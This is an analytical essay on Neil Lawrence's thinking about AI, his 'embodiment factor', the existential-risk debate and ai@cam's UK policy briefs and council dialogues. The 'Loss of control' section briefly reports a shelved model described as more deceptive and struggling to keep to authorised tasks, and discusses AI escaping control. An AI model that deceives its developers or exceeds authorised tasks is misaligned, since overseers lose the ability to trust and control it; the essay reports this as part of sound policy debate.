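*Living Together* also contains a calculation that underlies much of Lawrence's later work. He divides an agent's computing power by its communication rate and calls the result the agent's embodiment factor. An agent with a higher factor can communicate a smaller share of what it computes.

| | Desktop computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10¹⁰ operations a second | 10¹⁸ operations a second |
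| Communication | 10⁹ bits a second | 10² bits a second |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10¹⁶ |
| Time needed to send one second's computing, at one bit per operation | 10 seconds | about 300 million years |

The human figures are rough. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so Lawrence used an estimate of what it would take to simulate one. For communication he took a figure of 60 bits a second for talking or reading and rounded it up to 100.

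The numbers have varied since. In a 2024 talk, *AI needs to serve people, science, and society*, Lawrence and Montgomery gave 20 minutes for the machine and 5 billion years for the human, although the rounded inputs on the slide give about 1 billion years. Lawrence often says that computers communicate 300 million times faster than people, while Phelan gives 30 million. The gap is so large that an error of a factor of ten, or even a thousand, would not affect the argument.

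Lawrence thinks the narrow channel explains a good deal of human life. Because people can't transmit what they are thinking, they have to model one another. He gives the example of a man who comes home to a grieving partner and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. She hears the kettle and bursts into tears, because she knows that he knows. Two computers wouldn't need to model each other, because they could copy the data across.

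People and machines are very different, but the difference isn't reassuring. On Lawrence's own figures, a computer that matched the human brain's 10¹⁸ operations a second and kept its ordinary gigabit connection would have an embodiment factor of 10⁹. That is ten million times lower than a person's, because the computer would communicate ten million times faster. Lawrence accepted in 2017 that machines were already overtaking people at many tasks because they share information so efficiently.

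He ended that paper by warning that people should fear non-sentient intelligence. He called the existing kind System Zero, meaning the algorithms that learn from our data what we will click on and then give us more of it. They serve our impulses rather than our aspirations, and we barely notice them. This is a good account of social media, but it is less convincing as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Lawrence cites for the fear of a sentient machine with the wrong goals. Bostrom's argument requires a capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal, whether or not the system is sentient.

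Lawrence makes a similar slip in *The Atomic Human*, where he writes that none of the AI systems he has built "has expressed any ill will towards me" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics project at the University of Texas). But a machine could do enormous damage without ill will.

### Human-analogue machines

Lawrence thinks LLMs would transform society even if nobody improved them again. He calls them human-analogue machines, after the analogue computer, which uses a physical system to stand in for the thing being studied. On *Skin in the game*, a podcast from the software investor Hg, he mentions the MONIAC, which used flowing water to model the movement of money through an economy. He argues that the internal states of an LLM stand in for human ideas in much the same way. To predict the next word across a vast amount of text, a model has to capture some of the culture that produced the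 text, including notions such as beauty and obscenity that people recognise but can't define. This lets people instruct a computer in ordinary language.

Lawrence sees the same limit in these systems that he described to the Lords, which is that a machine has no reputation to lose. When his coding assistant listed "AI Assistants" as the author of a plan, he objected, although it had written most of the lines. He considers people's vulnerability to such a loss the part of them that a machine can't replace, and he thinks it matters even where the machine's judgement is better.

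The AI-assisted proofs of 2026 are evidence against taking "analogue" to mean that LLMs only rearrange what people have already said. In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider, its system was running an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. A proof-checking program has verified the proof, and Scott Aaronson says human experts have understood it. The model could not have copied the proof from its training text, since nobody had written one.

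Lawrence never ruled this out. He told Koetsier that developers might well add reasoning abilities to LLMs, but that he found the interface more interesting. His point about responsibility also still holds, because a proof doesn't give a machine a reputation. But that point is about who should make decisions, so it doesn't answer the worry about what machines can do. If anything, a machine's lack of a stake makes the worry worse, because nobody can restrain it by threatening its reputation.

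### Does talk of extinction distract?

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published a test of the distraction claim in the journal *PNAS*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present problems such as bias, and some about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more overall.

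This is good evidence that the public can worry about two things at once, but much weaker evidence about ministers, whom Lawrence was addressing. Their departments must divide a limited number of officials and limited parliamentary time between problems, a constraint that survey participants don't face.

The evidence that existential-risk framings distracted government is mixed. By the time of the Bletchley summit, the Online Safety Bill had become law and the digital markets bill was due back in the Commons on 20 November. The government weakened the digital markets bill, but Connected by Data blamed lobbying by big technology companies, not talk of extinction. In the days before the summit, ministers had also announced £118 million for AI skills and a £100 million fund for AI in health and life sciences. But the Lords committee later judged that government attention had become too narrow,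 and the national data strategy had stalled. Showing distraction would require an example of work that officials dropped because they were busy with frontier AI, and neither Lawrence nor the other critics gave one.

### Who benefits from the fear

Lawrence also questions the technology industry's motives. On the Hg podcast he said that technology chief executives are "ripe for disruption" and trying to protect their businesses. He argued that if people believe superintelligence is coming and is too complicated for them to understand, a small firm has no reason to try anything for itself. He told Koetsier that the companies' share prices already reflect an expectation that they will own AI, so their staff have to go along with the story whether or not they believe it.

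Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute has made the same accusation. She told the Science Media Centre that big technology companies were using the fear of AI as a "distraction technique", just as governments were working out how to regulate them.

The accusation may well be true of some executives, but the danger could still be real. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the leaders now calling for a slowdown may be self-serving, but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Many of the people giving the warning have no AI company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and Bengio is a university professor. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in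 which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster.

Lawrence has interests too. He co-founded Trent AI, according to Next Frontier AI's *Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge* (2026), and a start-up does better in a market that big tech companies don't control. Financial interests are no reason to reject his views on competition or an executive's warning about safety.

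He also told Hg that almost none of his colleagues believe in superintelligence, but the belief he described was that someone can copy a human being into a computer. A researcher can think that idea ridiculous and still fear what a very capable machine might do.

### Loss of control

Lawrence does think AI could lead to disaster, but the disaster he has in mind is political. He told Koetsier that the idea of existential risk treats two separate problems, extreme concentrations of power and decisions made without people, as one. He thinks the concentration of power would cause a collapse long before any superintelligence arrived, and he pointed to CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update disabled computers around the world in 2024. In *The software of the past versus the Software of the future*, Lawrence (2024) compared OpenAI's Sam Altman to the sorcerer's apprentice, who casts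 a spell he can't control, and warned of "information totalitarianism" as technology companies weaken the institutions of an open society.

When Phelan asked about machines slipping out of control, Lawrence replied, "To the extent that it could happen, it has already happened." He meant that people in banking, law and accounting can no longer apply their own judgement to a case, because the software doesn't allow it.

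This is a real loss of control, and the Post Office scandal shows how much it can hurt people. But a model could also misbehave in ways its makers did not intend, and the evidence for that has grown. The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that current systems could not yet escape human control but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model a few weeks before its planned release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

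OpenAI caught the problem in time, and a model that strays from its task is very far from one that could kill everybody. Still, the problem is hard to explain as a concentration of power or a badly designed office system. It also doesn't fit well with the idea that safety fears are marketing, since a company can't sell a model it has shelved.

Nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in his TIME article *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Wood (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton calls the risk of losing control significant but says experts are guessing at the odds. If Hinton is right, Irving's figure deserves little weight as a number, and so does Lawrence's confidence that the threat isn't worth a minister's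 time.

Lawrence's position has changed very little since 2023, though he now states it more bluntly. On the Hg podcast, apparently from the end of 2025, he called advocates of superintelligence naive, and even stupid. His views have changed more clearly since 2017, when he wanted engineers to make machines self-aware so that they could explain their decisions to people. He now stresses that a machine can never be accountable for a decision. In January 2026 he argued that progress in AI should be measured by its benefit to society, according to ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (2026), and in May he described AI as a radical change in society's information infrastructure. He made both statements before OpenAI shelved its model and before the autumn's warnings.

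## Policy briefs and public dialogues

ai@cam publishes its advice to government with two other Cambridge groups, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy and the Bennett School of Public Policy (formerly the Bennett Institute). Three of their briefs deal with national AI strategy. Lawrence signed the forewords to the first two and spoke to the press about the third. Other people wrote the first, however, and they criticised a government policy that he had praised four months earlier.

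### The case against a British model

*Generative AI* (Glenster and Gilbert, 2023) called it "unrealistic" for the UK to become a global leader in developing foundation models. Ann Kristin Glenster is a technology lawyer at the Minderoo Centre, and Sam Gilbert is a former start-up executive affiliated with the Bennett Institute. Lawrence signed the foreword with the economist Diane Coyle and with Gina Neff, who ran the Minderoo Centre.

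Their main reason was money. Training a model took thousands of specialised chips at about $10,000 each. The Chancellor had announced a £900 million supercomputer, but it would not be running until 2026, and none of the three big cloud companies had a suitable cluster of chips in Britain. Even Stability AI, a British company, trained its models in the United States. The British venture capital market was worth $31 billion in 2022, compared with $235 billion in the United States. Investors also tend to give a start-up about £1 million for a first version and more once it has customers, which doesn't work for a product that costs far more than that before anyone can use it.

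Glenster and Gilbert also doubted that success would be worth much. Most developers trained on the same public data, and Meta was giving away a powerful model, so competition might push prices down. Yet a few pages earlier they had predicted that a handful of developers would come to dominate and raise prices, making it expensive to rely on foreign models.

They wanted Britain to lead in applying models instead. They argued that the gains would come from changing how ordinary firms work, and that only a minority of firms used even existing digital tools well. They proposed tax credits for businesses that adopt generative AI, prizes for employees who find good uses for it, and lobbying to bring the cloud companies' chips to Britain. The argument is sensible, but the evidence for the gains was thin in 2023. The claim that programmers write code up to 55% faster came from GitHub, which sells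 the tool they used, and the only case study featured an entrepreneur whose project Gilbert was involved in, as the brief discloses.

### An AI Bill

Glenster and Gilbert described the White Paper's five principles as "so vague as to be nearly vacuous". That June, Lawrence had told the technology secretary that he strongly supported the White Paper.

Glenster and Gilbert's disagreement with Lawrence is narrow. Lawrence backed the plan to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, and Glenster and Gilbert called that part more concrete and pragmatic than the European Union's approach, but they objected to leaving the principles without legal force. A company has little reason to follow a voluntary principle unless doing so gives it a competitive advantage, and a regulator can't enforce one that falls outside the powers Parliament has given it. They also found it unclear how far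 public bodies were using tools such as the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which Lawrence had urged ministers to continue with.

In the foreword, Lawrence and his colleagues welcomed the proposed AI Bill. He may have lost some faith in voluntary principles over the summer, or he may have thought a Bill fitted the plan he had backed. The second is plausible because ministers had said they would consider legally requiring regulators to take the principles into account.

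The Bill would write an ethical framework into law across several sectors and clarify who is liable when a British firm builds on someone else's model. It would also forbid high-risk uses, for example in running critical infrastructure. This is an odd proposal in a brief that wanted much wider use of AI, and taken literally it is stricter than the EU's draft law, which Glenster and Gilbert themselves summarise as allowing high-risk uses under conditions such as transparency and oversight.

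They left existential risk aside, partly because the Frontier AI Taskforce was already working on it. This is a milder reason than Lawrence's, which was that the subject is a distraction. But the taskforce depended on companies' goodwill, and they missed the chance to propose powers for it in a Bill, which was the obvious place to do so.

### Starting from social need

The second brief, ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, came out in December 2024, while the new Labour government was preparing its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Lawrence, Coyle, Neff and Jessica Montgomery signed the foreword. They argued that public dialogues over almost a decade had reached much the same conclusion, that people want AI to help with health, public services and shared prosperity. Governments had mostly tried to increase the supply of AI and hoped that useful applications would follow.

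ai@cam went as far as to say that AI had played "little role" in tackling any of the complex problems facing many societies. It gave one example, the hundreds of tools that researchers built to detect Covid-19, none of which helped. One failure in an emergency is not much support for so broad a claim.

The brief is better on regulation. By May 2024, 13 regulators had told ministers how they were dealing with AI, and ai@cam compared their answers. The nuclear regulator had published a report on AI and its safety rules in 2021, whereas the energy regulator was still consulting. Few gave examples of enforcement. ai@cam therefore asked for an analysis of which existing rules apply to each use of AI. This would identify gaps, where no regulator has the power to stop a harmful use, and overlaps, where a use concerns more than one regulator. For example, software that ranks job applicants concerns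 the data protection regulator because it processes personal data and the equality regulator because it may discriminate, and the two could give employers contradictory advice.

Ministers could use such an analysis to decide where to spend scarce money and whether they need new laws. The previous government had set aside £10 million for AI skills at the 13 regulators, or less than £800,000 each. It had given £100 million to what became the AI Safety Institute. The comparison is a little unfair because testing advanced models requires expensive computers and staff, but £800,000 still pays for few engineers. ai@cam asked for the analysis but didn't attempt it, so the brief doesn't identify which gaps are dangerous.

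ai@cam warned that debate about public computing had focused on the size of a supercomputer and neglected the question of who would use it. AI researchers like chips that do fast, low-precision arithmetic. Climate scientists need more precise calculations, which are slower, and often need ordinary processors as well. If a facility keeps every processor busy to be efficient, its users may wait a long time to try a small experiment. ai@cam recommended a mix of hardware, more flexible queues, and engineers who can help a newcomer move a project from a laptop to a larger machine.

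ai@cam gave similarly practical advice on the National Data Library, the government's plan to open up public data for research and services. A 2017 law already lets departments share data to improve services, but officials are often unsure what it allows, so they don't use it. Researchers may copy articles for non-commercial analysis if they have lawful access to them, but publishers' software can block the downloads. Hospitals and local surgeries record the same facts in different formats and codes. A new library would solve none of these problems by itself, and ai@cam suggested starting with a few real projects and fixing whatever obstructed them.

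### From a national model to AI sovereignty

The third brief, ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), names no individual authors. It draws on a workshop that ai@cam held in July 2025 to help DSIT develop its thinking. AI sovereignty here means a country's ability to influence or control the AI systems on which its economy, security and democracy depend. ai@cam doubted that the government's £2 billion of AI investment was buying this ability, and asked whether it amounted to "sovereignty or to managed dependence".

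It thought the problem was a lack of coordination. One part of government paid for research and computers, another tested models, and public bodies bought AI from established foreign companies without considering the effect on either. ai@cam wanted someone in government to take responsibility for the whole, and proposed four ways to use powers that ministers already had:

- The NHS and other public bodies could act as early, reliable customers for British AI firms, and ask of each contract whether it builds British capability or deepens dependence.
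- Competition policy could stop suppliers from locking customers in.
- Agreements with large AI companies could require them to share knowledge and develop products jointly, as well as giving access to models.
- Public computers and public contracts could support open-source models.

The first proposal addresses a real difficulty. ai@cam cites Tract, an AI company that closed after two years and whose founders called the British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". But a British firm's product may run on an American model, in which case the NHS has bought British and still depends on the American supplier. The British product may also be worse or dearer, and ai@cam doesn't say how much extra a hospital should pay. The third proposal needs bargaining power. Government had signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Cohere, and it isn't obvious why any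 of them would teach a potential competitor. (ai@cam calls all four American. Cohere is Canadian, which matters in a brief about whom to depend on, and Lawrence had told the Lords that Britain should work with Canada.)

Open-source models seem the most promising of the four because they address ai@cam's main security worry, which is that a foreign supplier can remotely and immediately cut off or alter an AI system in a way it can't with a shipment of vaccines. Nobody can do this to an open model running on a British computer.

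The brief completes the move away from the sovereign LLM that the AI Council had proposed in December 2022. Lawrence's subgroup had softened that idea within months, and in October 2023 Glenster and Gilbert gave up on leadership in building models. By 2025, ai@cam put the cost of training an advanced model at over £1 billion, twice the maximum budget of the government's new Sovereign AI Unit. It proposed that ministers ask which parts of the supply chain would give Britain an advantage, rather than whether to build foundation models. The fear of dependence was the same as in 2022, but the proposed remedy was now to buy and regulate well instead of building a model.

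Some participants at the July workshop still worried about models. ai@cam's summary of the discussion lists foundation models among the areas most critical to sovereignty where Britain is weak. ai@cam accepts that some security and democratic functions may need domestic control, but it doesn't say which ones, and a minister would need the most help deciding that.

The change also meant an awkward reversal, because Glenster and Gilbert had wanted government to lobby the big cloud companies to install their chips in Britain. In September 2025 Microsoft announced £22 billion of British infrastructure and Google £5 billion for infrastructure and research, but ai@cam now worried that such deals would deepen dependence. Both positions have some merit, since chips in Britain let the NHS keep its data in the country, but American law may still reach an American company's servers there.

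When the brief came out, Lawrence said the question was whether Britain would use its strengths "strategically or squander them", according to ai@cam's *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025).

### What the public dialogues asked

In a public dialogue, organisers recruit members of the public, give them information and time to discuss it, and ask for their hopes, worries and conditions. In September 2024 ai@cam held dialogues in Liverpool and Cambridge with the Kavli Centre and Hopkins Van Mil, a research agency that specialises in such dialogues. The sessions covered health, education, energy, and crime and policing, all taken from the Labour government's "missions".

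ai@cam reported in its December 2024 brief that participants hoped AI would relieve public servants of paperwork and leave them more time for people. They wanted a human with the skill and authority to overrule it, a way to challenge its decisions, and independent bodies strong enough to stand up to technology companies. They doubted that overstretched services could make any of this happen. ai@cam describes themes but doesn't give numbers, so readers can't tell whether a view was held by most participants or only a few.

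The next dialogue was about local councils. Hopkins Van Mil recruited 95 Cambridgeshire residents who broadly reflected the UK population, according to ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026). For five days in November 2025 they watched videos, including an introduction to AI by Lawrence, and responded online to fictional examples such as a system that identifies people at risk of homelessness. They also discussed their hopes and concerns in an AI-prompted conversation. Two days later, 29 of them met in Cambridge to work out principles. In May 2026, 26 of the original 95 came back to question researchers about six real projects. The organisers chose three of the 26 specifically to include more people from poorer backgrounds, especially those with experience of social housing.

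The main questions were what residents hoped for and feared, what limits they would set, and what good use of AI would look like. Residents wanted councils to use AI only for a real need, keep human staff easy to reach, name a person responsible for each system, and spend any savings on services. They also wanted their data kept in the UK. By May they worried more about energy, water and entry-level jobs. Many assumed that all AI resembled ChatGPT, and were reassured to learn that some of the projects used small, specialised programs.

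ai@cam commissioned the dialogue, its leaders introduced the subject, and the researchers presented their own projects, so there was a risk that residents would be too polite. They weren't. When researchers presented a system to predict which council homes would need repairs, one tenant replied that the council already knew about her freezing house and did nothing.

ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) goes too far when it says people are no longer asking whether councils should use AI. One participant wanted the option to have no part in it, and others asked why a housing project needed AI when a filtered search would do. The organisers had also mostly asked how councils should use AI, which makes it unsurprising that the answers were about how. And 26 people who have spent days on a subject are a poor guide to what the wider public now thinks. The number of participants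 has grown in the telling too. ai@cam claims more than 120, apparently by counting the 26 twice.

Residents said they valued the university's independence from companies. DeepMind endowed Lawrence's chair, and ai@cam says it is developing partnerships with major technology companies, so ai@cam will have to work to keep their trust.

### Bin lorries and fly-tipping

The November findings helped to set the criteria for ai@cam's AI for Local Government Accelerator, which pairs Cambridge researchers with councils. Six projects received £25,000 each from the £180,000 that central government provided. Councils also influenced the choice of projects. They presented 21 of their own at an event in November, according to ai@cam's *What Local Government Needs from AI* (2025), and ai@cam says the six funded projects address problems that councils had named as priorities.

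One of the six tries to find fly-tipping, the illegal dumping of rubbish. Councils usually learn about it from residents' complaints. But many bin lorries already carry cameras, and the researchers are training software to recognise dumped waste in the footage. The system blurs faces and number plates, records the place and time, and sends a photograph to council staff, who check it before anyone acts.

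In November, residents had been very keen on a fictional bin lorry that spotted potholes. In May they were pleased to see something similar, but many said fly-tipping alone wasn't a major issue for them. They thought the council's difficulty was clearing rubbish, not hearing about it. They asked about villages where the lorries don't go, and whether the software would report a sofa someone had left out for a neighbour. Several suggested the crew could just press a button when they saw a heap of rubbish. The researchers should test this suggestion against their software, since it might do the same job for less.

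The residents had some influence on the programme, but it is hard to say how much. The project is low-risk and includes human checks, as their principles favour. They might well have chosen potholes as the problem to work on, which South Cambridgeshire District Council says the system could later detect too.

### Effects on government

The government has paid for some of this work, which is stronger evidence of trust than a meeting. Besides the £180,000, a project that ai@cam supports has won over £200,000 through the AI Security Institute to write guidance for councils on using AI. Jennifer Schooling, who also spoke at the residents' first workshop, leads the project. Lawrence complained in 2023 that the institute's predecessor would struggle to get its knowledge to the rest of government, and this grant is a small attempt to do that.

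ai@cam claims more than this. Its annual report for 2025–26 speaks of "policy frameworks adopted by government" but doesn't name one. It also says that the sovereignty brief led to a briefing for DSIT's AI team in January 2026 and to the government's Sovereign AI Forum in Cambridge in February, with over 20 senior industry leaders. These events show that officials were interested, as they had been before the brief existed. They don't show that anyone changed a policy.

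ai@cam's publications suggest that ministers were slow to follow its central recommendation. In December 2024 ai@cam asked them to pay more attention to demand. Eleven months later it still found the demand side "underdeveloped", and in April 2026 Lawrence told MPs much the same.

His work for the medicines regulator may have a more direct effect. The National Commission on AI in Healthcare, where he chairs a working group, is responsible for reviewing the current rules and recommending a new framework. It can identify where the existing rules fall short in medicine, as ai@cam wanted done for every sector in 2024, and report its findings directly to the body that enforces them.
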